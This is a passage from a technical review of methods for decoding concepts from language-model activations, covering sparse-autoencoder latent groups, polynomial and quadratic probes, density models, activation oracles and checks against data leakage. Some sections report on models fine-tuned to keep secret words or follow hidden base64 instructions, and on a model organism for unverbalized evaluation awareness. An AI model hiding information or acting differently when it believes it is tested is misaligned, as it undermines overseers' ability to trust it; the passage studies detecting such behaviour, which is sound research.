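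They then trained five kinds of SAE on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19. For each of several concepts, they selected latents one at a time to explain as much of the variance in the concept's manifold as possible. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of selected latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which is dilution. In most SAEs, some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, and so peaked every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

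Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents, using the three best latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings separated the groups clearly, but so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. The similarity of the latents' dictionary directions and the ordinary correlation between their values did not separate the groups. Nine latents are too few to show that the Ising model is worth the extra work.

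The Ising method also recovered groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels, and it found a new group for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing.

### Training with dependencies in mind

Another approach is to change the SAE so that it breaks up fewer concepts in the first place. In image models, a latent for grass may be active on some patches of a lawn and silent on their neighbours. Mencattini and colleagues tried to prevent this with Spatial-SAE, which splits each patch's latents into a smooth part *s* and a local part *r*. It estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, then uses the local part to explain what is left. The loss includes a term

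$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i\sim j} w_{ij}\,\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2$$

that adds up the differences between neighbouring patches *i* and *j*, with weights $w_{ij}$. Read as a prior, this term contains two patches at once, so the prior no longer splits into one factor per patch. A second term encourages contrast between the local parts of neighbours.

They tested it on DINOv2, an image model, using photographs in which annotators had labelled every region. For each class of object, they found the latent that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a linear probe. This ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4% with TopK, and it also rose for the other three SAE designs. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine detail. The improved latents still scored far below a linear probe, so dependence between patches explains only part of the gap. Lubana and colleagues propose a similar split for text, between what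 earlier tokens predict and what is new at the current token.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, addressed the directions in the dictionary instead. Earlier work had shown that a second, smaller SAE could rebuild an "Einstein" latent's direction from directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson trained the two SAEs in alternation and penalised the main one when its directions were easy to compose. If $\hat{w}_i$ is the small SAE's reconstruction of direction $w_i$, the penalty for that latent is

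$$p_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert w_i-\hat{w}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where σ² now sets how close the reconstruction must be. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a poor one.

On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE and 1,800 in the small one, the best setting reduced the average strength of association between pairs of latents by 7.5% but increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. The measure of association was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether each latent is active. Levinson also had a language model use a description of each latent to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved.

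In one example, the ordinary SAE had a single latent for the word "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". The original latent scored 0.73, and the two new ones scored 0.68 and 0.17, so the split made the meanings more specific without making the latents easier to describe. Levinson reports no probing scores. Lower correlation between latents doesn't necessarily help a decoder, since accurate latents for concepts that occur together should be correlated.

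### PolySAE and products of latents

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, allow combinations instead of discouraging them. An ordinary SAE can represent "Starbucks" with a latent of its own, or with latents for "star" and "coffee", but their sum looks the same whether the text is about the company or merely mentions both. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder and adds products of latents to the reconstruction:

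$$\hat{x} = c + Wz + \lambda_2\,C\big[(Uz)\odot(Uz)\big] + \text{a similar term for triples}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix *U* computes typically 64 weighted sums of the latents, and the matrix *C* turns their squares into directions in activation space. Squaring a sum produces products of latents, since $(z_1+z_2)^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2+2z_1z_2$, and the term $2z_1z_2$ is non-zero only when both latents are active. The 64 squares therefore cover all 134 million pairs of 16,384 latents. On GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

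Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three SAE designs and six classification datasets. The probe read either the single latent with the largest difference in means or five latents. The table shows F1 scores (in per cent) averaged over designs and datasets. The five-latent scores are calculated from the reported gains.

| Model | One latent: SAE | One latent: PolySAE | Five latents: SAE | Five latents: PolySAE |
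|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

With one latent, PolySAE outscores the ordinary SAE by about 8 points on average. With five, the lead stays about the same in the Pythia models but shrinks in GPT-2 and almost vanishes in Gemma, the largest and newest of the four. With Gemma's TopK design, the ordinary SAE scores higher, at 84.6 to PolySAE's 77.6. In every model, decoding from five ordinary latents also works better than decoding from one PolySAE latent, so reading a few more latents is an easier way to improve decoding than retraining the SAE.

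The probes use only latents, not products, as inputs, so PolySAE's advantage must come from how the extra terms change the latents during training. The products may not account for all of this advantage, because requiring the rows of *U* to be perpendicular raised F1 from 75.0 to 77.9 in a GPT-2 version that already had them. The comparison also omits a linear probe on raw units, which SAE probes have mostly failed to beat.

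Koromilas and colleagues checked whether the products merely reflect which latents often appear together. Across pairs of latents in GPT-2, the strength of the learned interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both were active, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. The interactions therefore don't just reflect co-occurrence, although this alone doesn't make them meaningful. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger interactions on whether they matched a sensible combination of the two concepts, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1.

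### When to read latents as a group

Decoding from a group of latents makes sense when a single latent is precise but misses many positives, as in absorption, or when the property has ordered or cyclical values, such as dates, colours and temperatures. We can quickly find the rest of the group by inspecting the positives that the best latent misses. If the same few latents are active on most of these positives, we can add them to the probe and refit it.

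Ranking latents one at a time can miss a group that is informative when combined. Suppose ten equally common sports each have a latent that is 1 when the sport appears and 0 otherwise. Each latent's mean differs by only 0.1 between sport texts and other texts. A latent for competition that is active on 40% of sport texts and 20% of others has a difference of 0.2, so it ranks above all ten. By itself it gives 60% accuracy on balanced data, while the ten sport latents together give 100%. Greedy selection, or an L1 penalty on many candidates, is less likely to miss the group.

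A logistic regression on the chosen latents already accounts for their correlations, so it doesn't require fitting an Ising model first. The Ising model is more useful for finding a group of latents when there are no labels, or for working out why several latents matter.

### Telling dependence from co-occurrence

Two latents can be active together because they represent parts of one concept, or because the texts in the dataset happen to combine two concepts. A probe can use either kind of association, but the second may not hold on new data.

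Two very common latents will often be active together by chance, so raw counts of co-occurrence are a poor measure of dependence. The phi coefficient corrects for how often each latent is active. If two latents are each active on 1% of tokens, we would expect both to be active on 0.01% of tokens by chance. If both are in fact active on 0.1%, phi is 0.09, which looks small even though the overlap is ten times the expected amount.

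A common cause, such as recipes in the earlier example, can produce a nonzero phi between two latents. To account for it, we can measure the association separately in texts where the recipe latent is active and texts where it is not, or fit an Ising model that includes all three latents. Neither method can correct for a common cause that no latent represents. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million possible couplings, so we would fit the model to only a subset of the latents, and any latent left out can create false couplings between those that remain.

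The most direct test is to measure the latents on different texts. If flour and ovens are associated only because the data contain many recipes, the association should weaken in texts about factories or wheat farming. If a basketball latent has absorbed part of sport, the sport latent should stay inactive on basketball texts from every source. Similar dictionary directions can also suggest a shared concept. In the absorption example, the basketball direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the sport direction. But a low similarity doesn't rule out a shared concept, because latents that tile a circle can point in opposite directions if they are on opposite sides of it.

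## Decoders with interactions, density models and decoders that answer in words

The correlations discussed so far change the best weights for a linear decoder. Correlations can also be the only difference between two classes, in which case no linear decoder works well. Decoding such a property takes a non-linear decoder, such as one that multiplies units together. A few properties require this, but in the main comparison on harmful requests, which covered four language models, a non-linear decoder improved on a linear probe by at most about 1.5 points of F1. The gain was larger on one other dataset.

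### When the correlation is the signal

Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes, but their correlation is +0.8 in class 1 and −0.8 in class 0. Any weighted sum of the units has a mean of 0 in both classes. With the cut-off at 0, a linear decoder is therefore right 50% of the time, and its AUROC is 0.5. Moving the cut-off helps a little, because the sum of the two units varies more in class 1. Assigning only activations with a sum above 1 to class 1 raises accuracy to 62%, but the decoder then misses 70% of that class. Logistic regression doesn't find this solution, because with balanced classes its loss is lowest when both weights are zero.

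The product of the units works much better. In class 1 the units tend to have the same sign, so their product is usually positive. Two Gaussian units with a mean of 0 and a correlation of ρ have the same sign with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

which is 0.795 when ρ = 0.8. The sign of the product therefore gives the right class 79.5% of the time.

The log-odds of two Gaussian classes show where the product comes from. If class *c* has mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, the log-odds of class 1 are

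$$\tfrac12\,x^\top\big(\Sigma_0^{-1}-\Sigma_1^{-1}\big)x+\big(\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1-\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0\big)^\top x+\text{constant}$$

When the classes share a covariance, the first term disappears and the decoder is LDA. When the covariances differ, the decoder is quadratic discriminant analysis, and the matrix in the first term weights the square of each unit's activation and the product of each pair of activations. In the example, everything cancels except $4.44\,x_1x_2$, so an activation of (1.0, 0.5) has log-odds of 2.2 and a probability of 0.90. Since these are the true log-odds, no decoder can be right more than 79.5% of the time.

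The choice of axes determines whether the decoder needs products. If we rotate the two units by 45 degrees, the new units are $u=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, and the log-odds become $2.22\,u^2-2.22\,v^2$, which has no $uv$ term. Similarly, we can write any quadratic decoder as a weighted sum of squares along suitable directions.

Quadratic decoders are hard to fit because they have so many weights. The residual stream of Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 entries, which form 14.5 million squares and products. The Gaussian probe that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used to choose units is also a quadratic decoder. With hundreds of units, its probabilities were badly overconfident because there were too few examples to estimate so many covariances.

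### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield and colleagues make interactions affordable by limiting the number of directions along which the decoder takes powers. Their truncated polynomial classifier calculates

$$s=b+w\cdot x+\sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{kr}\,(u_{kr}\cdot x)^k$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. For each higher degree *k*, the classifier projects the activation onto *R* learned directions, raises each projection to the power *k*, and adds up the results with weights λ. The weights on products of units are symmetric, meaning that the product of units 3 and 7 has the same weight in either order.

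The example with correlations of ±0.8 needs only squared terms along two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), with opposite signs of λ. With *R* = 1, the classifier has only one square, and its accuracy is at most 74%. Oldfield and colleagues found that *R* = 1 did not reliably improve on a linear probe, and they used *R* = 64. With *R* = 64 and terms up to degree five, the classifier needs 1.4 million weights for Gemma-3-27B. A polynomial with a separate weight for every combination would need more than 10¹⁸.

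The classifier is trained one degree at a time. The linear probe is fitted first and frozen. The quadratic terms are then fitted to improve its predictions and frozen before the cubic terms are fitted. The classifier therefore still works if it is cut off after any degree. When all the terms were trained together instead, the shortened versions were unreliable.

This allows early exit. The classifier calculates the linear score and continues to the next degree only if the probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, a prompt with probability 0.97 would stop at the linear probe, while one with probability 0.70 would continue. Most prompts are easy, so this cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

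The main test used WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive a classifier. It has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. The table shows test F1 in per cent, averaged over five training runs, for whichever of two layers did better on validation data. The bilinear probe uses only pairwise products. The MLP, a small neural network with one hidden layer, has about as many weights as the polynomial.

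| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points on all four models. The bilinear probe does better than the polynomial on Llama and almost as well on Gemma, so terms above degree two seem to contribute little on those two models. On Qwen, neither the bilinear probe nor the MLP improves on the linear probe.

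On validation prompts, which come from the same source as the training prompts, the polynomial's lead on Qwen was 1.85 points (97.62 against 95.77). This lead almost disappeared on the test set, where every decoder scored about ten points lower. Much of what the interaction terms captured on Qwen was apparently specific to the training data.

Oldfield and colleagues also report larger gains for some kinds of harm. The polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes. These two categories stood out among many, and the results come from layer 40 of Gemma, where the linear probe was not at its best. Moving the linear probe from layer 40 to layer 32 raised its overall F1 from 86.86 to 88.03, a larger gain than adding interactions at layer 32. It would be worth checking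 whether the category gains hold at layer 32.

Results were more encouraging on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, where F1 rose from 46.3 with the linear probe to 57.7 with the polynomial probe, again at layer 40. Precision and recall both improved, so a better cut-off for the linear probe would not explain all of the gain.

A polynomial also shows how much each pair of units contributed to a score, which an MLP doesn't. In practice, these contributions explain little. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the score was 18.11 after adding the second-degree terms, and each of the strongest pairs contributed only 0.005. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are too dense for people to understand, and suggest fitting polynomials to SAE latents instead. They have not tested the classifier on small datasets, where they expect it to need a stronger penalty.

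### Multiplying the scores of simple probes

If we know which features interact, we can train a linear probe for each and multiply their scores, instead of searching through millions of pairs of units. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested this on subject-verb agreement. A plural verb is correct after a plural subject and wrong after a singular one, so we need to know whether each is singular or plural to tell if they agree.

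They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied each one to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. They compared three ways of predicting agreement from these scores: a weighted sum, a quadratic with a weight for every square and product, and the product of two weighted sums plus a linear term. The table shows the AUROC for three Pythia language models.

| Model | Weighted sum | All products | One product |
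|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The quadratic contains the single product as a special case but does worse because it overfits, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the training data. Probes fitted to the raw activations of the two words, including a bilinear one, scored 20 to 32 points below the single product. When data are limited, modelling a little of the joint structure works better than modelling all of it, as with covariance.

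Lee and Kondor found a similar gain in a safety task, flagging conversations in which the model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear decoder on two scores, one for the risk of the request and one for refusal, reached an AUROC of 0.906, while the product of the two scores alone reached 0.976.

Both labels were built to require a product, so these results show that the method works when there is an interaction to find, but not that such properties are common. A product is necessary when the effect of one feature reverses depending on another, but not for detecting "harmful request *and* compliance", because a weighted sum of two clean scores with a high enough cut-off can detect that both are present.

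A quadratic probe can decode any label that depends on whether two binary features match. Lee and Kondor placed two such features in a 64-dimensional space and tested whether probes could detect when they were equal. A linear probe was 50.1% accurate, while a quadratic probe was 100% accurate. In a harder series of tasks, with labels alternating around a circle, a polynomial of degree *N* solved the *N*th task almost perfectly, while one of degree *N* − 1 performed at chance, for every *N* from 2 to 8.

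Lee and Kondor also give a theoretical reason to prefer polynomials. The residual stream has no natural axes, so a good family of decoders should be able to produce the same scores after any rotation, stretch or shift of the activations. They prove that among families consisting of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of continuous functions, only polynomials up to some degree meet this condition. A decoder that uses only a few chosen products does not meet it. When they changed the axes of an artificial dataset, a full quadratic carried over exactly, but a probe restricted to its 50 original products failed completely.

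The theorem is a weaker argument against MLPs than it may appear. An MLP of fixed width can also absorb any such change of axes into its first layer, and it falls outside the theorem only because adding two MLPs generally produces a wider one. The low-rank polynomials that people use in practice fall outside it for a similar reason, since adding two of them generally produces one of higher rank.

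### Does the decoder read the answer or compute it?

Suppose a layer stores the grammatical number of the subject and of the verb, but the network has not compared them. A quadratic probe can still detect agreement accurately because it can make the comparison itself. If we concluded that the network represents agreement at this layer, we would be crediting the network with the probe's computation.

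The Othello model mentioned earlier is a real example. It stores whether a piece belongs to the current player or the opponent, not the piece's colour. The same stored value means black on one player's turn and white on the other's, so computing the colour requires multiplying that value by one for whose turn it is. Non-linear probes could do this, so the network at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

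The main argument for weak decoders is that the more a decoder can compute for itself, the less its success reveals about what the network has computed. In the extreme case, a decoder as capable as a language model could reconstruct the text from an early layer's activations and work out almost any property of the text.

The argument for stronger decoders also starts from the fact that the input already contained the information. On this view, a score measures only how easily one kind of decoder can extract the information, and there is no special reason to choose linear decoders. The network itself can compute more than weighted sums, since a feed-forward layer can approximate a product of two features. Linear probes can also underestimate how much information is present, as in the earlier example of two rare concepts sharing one unit.

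A linear probe can also compute a property rather than only read it from the activations. For example, a probe for "athlete" could add up separate features for ten sports, even though the network never uses the general category. With thousands of units and few examples, a linear probe can even memorise arbitrary labels, which is why researchers use control tasks. Weak and strong decoders therefore differ only in degree, and Oldfield and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal to report a probe's accuracy together with its complexity.

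Much of the disagreement comes from using decoders for different purposes. Someone building a monitor needs accurate predictions, and it doesn't matter whether the network or the decoder does the last step. For a claim about the network, it is better to keep the type of decoder fixed and compare layers. If a quadratic probe can decode agreement from layer 5 onwards but a linear probe can do so only from layer 12, the network probably makes the comparison somewhere between those layers. Low-degree polynomials are useful here because we know what they can compute. If one product of two linear scores is enough, the network already provides both features and the decoder only multiplies them. With an MLP of the same accuracy, it is unclear how much of the computation the decoder does.

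### Mixtures of factor analysers

The decoders above learn only what separates labelled classes. A density model learns the distribution of all the activations without labels, and we can then search the model for parts that match a property.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions with a mixture of factor analysers. Each region *k* is a Gaussian with its own centre $\mu_k$ and covariance $C_k$:

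$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon,\qquad C_k=W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$$

The columns of $W_k$ are a few directions along which activations in the region vary together, and $z$ is the position along them. The diagonal matrix Ψ contains the variance of each unit's independent noise and is the same in every region. With 4,096 units and ten directions, describing a region takes about 45,000 numbers, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance matrix.

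Training starts from clusters of nearby activations, then adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from each region.

In the example with correlations of ±0.8, if we pool the two classes without their labels, both means are zero and the correlations cancel, so the overall covariance contains no information about the classes. A mixture of two regions with the same centre can still describe the data exactly, with $W_1=(0.89, 0.89)$, $W_2=(0.89,-0.89)$ and independent noise of variance 0.2. Assigning each activation to its more probable region then recovers the classes with 79.5% accuracy, and we need labels only to name the classes.

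Shafran and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in names of organisations. Others covered a broad topic, such as film genres, with directions that separated fantasy from television series. They examined 670 regions and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A broad concept such as emotion can therefore span several regions, and a decoder for that concept would have to combine them, much as it combines SAE latents that tile a manifold.

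The study tests whether a small set of components carries a variable by changing those components and checking that the model's answer changes as it should, rather than by measuring probe accuracy. The mixture scored 85.7% for the continent of a named entity in Gemma, compared with 71.7% for an SAE and 84.2% for DAS, the leading supervised method. It scored 80.2% for a variable that points to the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, compared with 64.9% for an SAE and 92.0% for DAS.

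Shafran and colleagues then restricted the test to the centres of the regions. Scores for continent, country and language stayed about the same, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%. Apparently, the region an activation lies in was enough for facts about places, while the position of the multiple-choice answer depended on how activations vary together inside a region. The result concerns interventions, but it suggests that local covariance could matter a great deal for decoding some variables and hardly at all for others.

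### Diffusion models of activations

A mixture still assumes that each region is Gaussian. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, drop this assumption and train a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, on a billion activations from the residual stream. Training mixes each activation $x$ with random noise ε,

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon,$$

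and the network learns to predict ε − *x* from the mixture. To do this well, it has to learn which combinations of values are likely. For two units with a correlation of 0.8, for instance, a noisy activation of (1, 0) at *t* = 0.5 most probably came from somewhere near (0.81, 0.48), because a high value in the first unit suggests one in the second. If activations were Gaussian, knowing the mean and covariance would be enough to make the best prediction. The diffusion model can also learn dependencies that a covariance matrix leaves out.

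Luo and colleagues report that samples from the model are nearly indistinguishable from real activations. Their main measure, the Fréchet distance, compares only means and covariances. They also plot the two largest principal components, but neither check would show whether the model reproduces more complicated dependencies.

For decoding, they added a little noise to an activation, fed it into the trained diffusion model and read that model's hidden units. They tested how well the single best unit solved each of the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. The table shows the average AUROC.

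| Units searched | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Residual stream | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Hidden units of the diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The diffusion model's units come closest to one concept per unit, and for Llama 1B its score was still rising with more training compute. Part of its lead over the residual stream may come from having more units to choose from. Based on the sizes Luo and colleagues give, the diffusion model for Llama 8B has about 98,000 such units, while the residual stream has 4,096 entries.

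A single-unit test also measures how neatly concepts are separated into individual units, rather than how well we can decode them. When we have labels, the baseline for decoding is a logistic regression on all the raw units. Reading an activation with the diffusion model takes a pass through a 3.4-billion-parameter network, so the model would need a clear advantage over that regression to be worth using as a monitor.

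### Asking questions about activations

A probe answers only the question it was trained to answer. In LatentQA, a task that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the decoder is a language model that receives activations and a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how they make the training data. They use a control prompt to give the target model an attribute, such as acting like a pirate, and record its activations. Another language model writes questions and answers about the attribute. They then fine-tune the decoder to give those answers from the activations.

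Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders for a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation $h$ at each placeholder becomes

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

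where $v$ is the activation from the target model. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so that activations from any layer arrive at a similar scale. It also means that the oracle receives only the direction of $v$ and loses any information in its length.

They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks such as the sentiment of a review, and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. The prediction examples need no labels, so they can come from any text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end GPU. Performance on new tasks mostly improved as they added each kind of data.

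The most demanding tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, the model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, the model follows instructions hidden in its prompt in base64, a text encoding. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. On three of four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind, although they were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

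We can ask an oracle a new question without labels for it, which is a large advantage over a probe when we don't know what to look for. But when four out of five answers are wrong, we can use them to decide what to investigate but can't treat them as measurements.

### Where an oracle's answer comes from

A language model used as a decoder can answer many questions without decoding the answer from the activations. It may infer the answer from the question, or recover the input text from the activations and work out the answer from that text. This is the most extreme form of the decoder-strength problem, because the decoder is as capable as the network it reads.

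Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how far this explains earlier results. They trained a LatentQA decoder on Llama-3.1-8B and asked it for simple facts about the subject of a text, such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave the ordinary model the text without activations. In a third test, they trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the ordinary model only the reconstruction.

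| Fact | Activations | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The decoder did better on the two questions about athletes but no better on average. These questions therefore can't show that it learned anything about the target model beyond the text given to that model. Li and colleagues also tested decoders that had learned facts the target model had not. These decoders often answered with those facts, wrongly attributing them to the target.

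The first check is therefore to give the same text to the same language model and see whether it answers equally well. The second is to withhold the activations or replace them with activations from another input. If an oracle is right 70% of the time with the correct activations and 62% of the time with activations from another input, only eight percentage points of its accuracy come from reading the correct activations.

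Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, ran both of these replacements. Their oracle reads an image generator's activations while the picture is half-finished and answers questions about the final image, such as the colour of an object that the prompt did not specify. It did poorly without activations and with activations from the wrong image. With the right activations, it beat a larger vision model that was given the half-finished picture, so its answers used information that was hard to see in that picture.

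The strictest test requires recovering information that is absent from the text. The secret-word task meets this standard well, because the word appears nowhere in the prompts and reconstructing them would not reveal it. The base64 task is less clear-cut, because its prompt contains the instruction in encoded form. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still counts text reconstruction among the main obstacles to evaluating oracles, and proposes changes that include better conversational training data and feeding in activations from several layers.

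The wording of a question can also bias the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" to find out whether a model believed it was being tested. Because language models can favour whichever option comes last, the paper asked in both orders and averaged the results. It also compared the scores of the two words instead of relying on the written answer. This comparison gives a graded result that we can evaluate like a probe's.

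Free-text answers are harder to evaluate. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle's answer does not indicate how certain it is, and in an earlier test about half of such answers were too generic to check. An omission from an answer is also only weak evidence that the activation lacks the missing information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

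There are few independent replications so far. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and model, and therefore leaves it out of the comparison. For a property with labelled examples, checking an oracle against a linear probe on the same activations takes little compute, and the probe's score has a known error rate.

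## Checking that a decoding accuracy is real

A decoder can do well on held-out examples for reasons unrelated to what the network represents. Test examples may have near-copies in the training set, the words of the prompt may reveal the label, or the decoder may have memorised arbitrary labels. Most checks for these errors take little compute once the activations are saved. The checks start with the data, because a faulty split invalidates every later comparison.

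### Split the data before anything else

Related texts have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) consists of pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split put one text of a pair in the training set and its twin in the test set, and the probe tended to give the test text its twin's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. With each pair kept together, it was 0.56 at the same layer and about 0.88 at the best layer. When near-copies share a label, separating them inflates accuracy instead, which is harder to notice because a high score looks like success.

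Splitting variants of the same problem between training and test data doesn't always inflate a probe's score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect corrupted reasoning in five models, then repeated the evaluation with all variants of a problem kept in one fold. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003. The stricter evaluation was needed to show that leakage was harmless in this case.

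Probes on individual tokens need training and test sets that share no documents. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar a model's activations are at two positions in one text. The similarity fades with distance, but more slowly in deeper layers. Activations from the same document are therefore partly redundant, and a random split by token would put some of them in each set.

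If the data come from several sources, holding out a whole source also helps. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) decoded the proficiency of language learners from their writing. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect, the probes beat the baseline by 0.141 on texts from the corpora used for training, but only 0.043 on texts from other corpora.

Printing a few token sequences at this stage can also reveal input errors. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* found that its software had inserted the beginning-of-text token twice for one Mistral model. With the extra token, the probe's AUROC was 0.534, which looked like a real negative result. Correcting the input changed both the chosen layer and the score.

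### Choose units, layer and penalty inside the training data

Choosing units before splitting the data can produce a high accuracy even when the activations contain no information about the classes. Suppose we label 200 texts at random, 100 per class, and record 4,096 units of independent noise. We use all 200 texts to pick the 50 units with the largest mean differences, then cross-validate a difference-in-means decoder on those units. It will be about 90% accurate. By chance, the top 50 units differ between the classes by about 0.4 standard deviations. These differences also appear in the held-out fold because we used its texts to select the units.

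*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) traces this warning to a 2002 study of gene expression, a field that also has thousands of variables and few examples. The remedy is to repeat the selection from scratch within each training fold. If we also have to choose a layer and a penalty, we can use nested cross-validation. The outer loop sets aside one fold for scoring, and we make all the choices in an inner loop of cross-validation on the remaining folds. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes one symptom of a mistake, which is that the whole procedure, including selection, scores above chance on random labels.

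Picking the best layer by its test score is a milder form of the same error. With 500 test examples and a true accuracy of 70% at every layer, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The best of 40 layers would exceed 70% by about 4.4 points if the errors in these measurements were independent. The errors are similar at neighbouring layers, so the inflation is smaller, but it can easily exceed the difference between two decoders. Researchers should therefore use the test set once, after all their choices are final.

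### Five baselines

A decoder's accuracy means little until we know how accurate a decoder could be without the network's computation. Each baseline in the table rules out a different explanation for the accuracy.

| Baseline | Explanation if it matches the probe |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common class | The probe has learned only how common the labels are |
| Classifier on the text alone | Particular words or the text's length give the label away |
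| Same probe on the embedding layer | The label was readable before the network computed anything |
| Same probe on an untrained network | Training the network did not make the label easier to read |
| Same probe with permuted labels | The probe is no better than chance, or there is leakage |

The usual text-only classifier is a logistic regression on word counts, weighted by TF-IDF so that rare words count more. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports each probe's margin over the better of this classifier and always guessing the most common class. A classifier that uses only single words may be too weak a test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tried pairs of words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length, and the character sequences did best.

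The text classifier needs as many labels as the probe. In Lee and Kondor's experiments, its AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. For sentiment it reached 0.83, while a probe on activations reached 0.97, probably because word counts miss negation and sarcasm. In McKenzie and colleagues' work on high-stakes conversations, a word-count classifier also did clearly worse than the attention probe.

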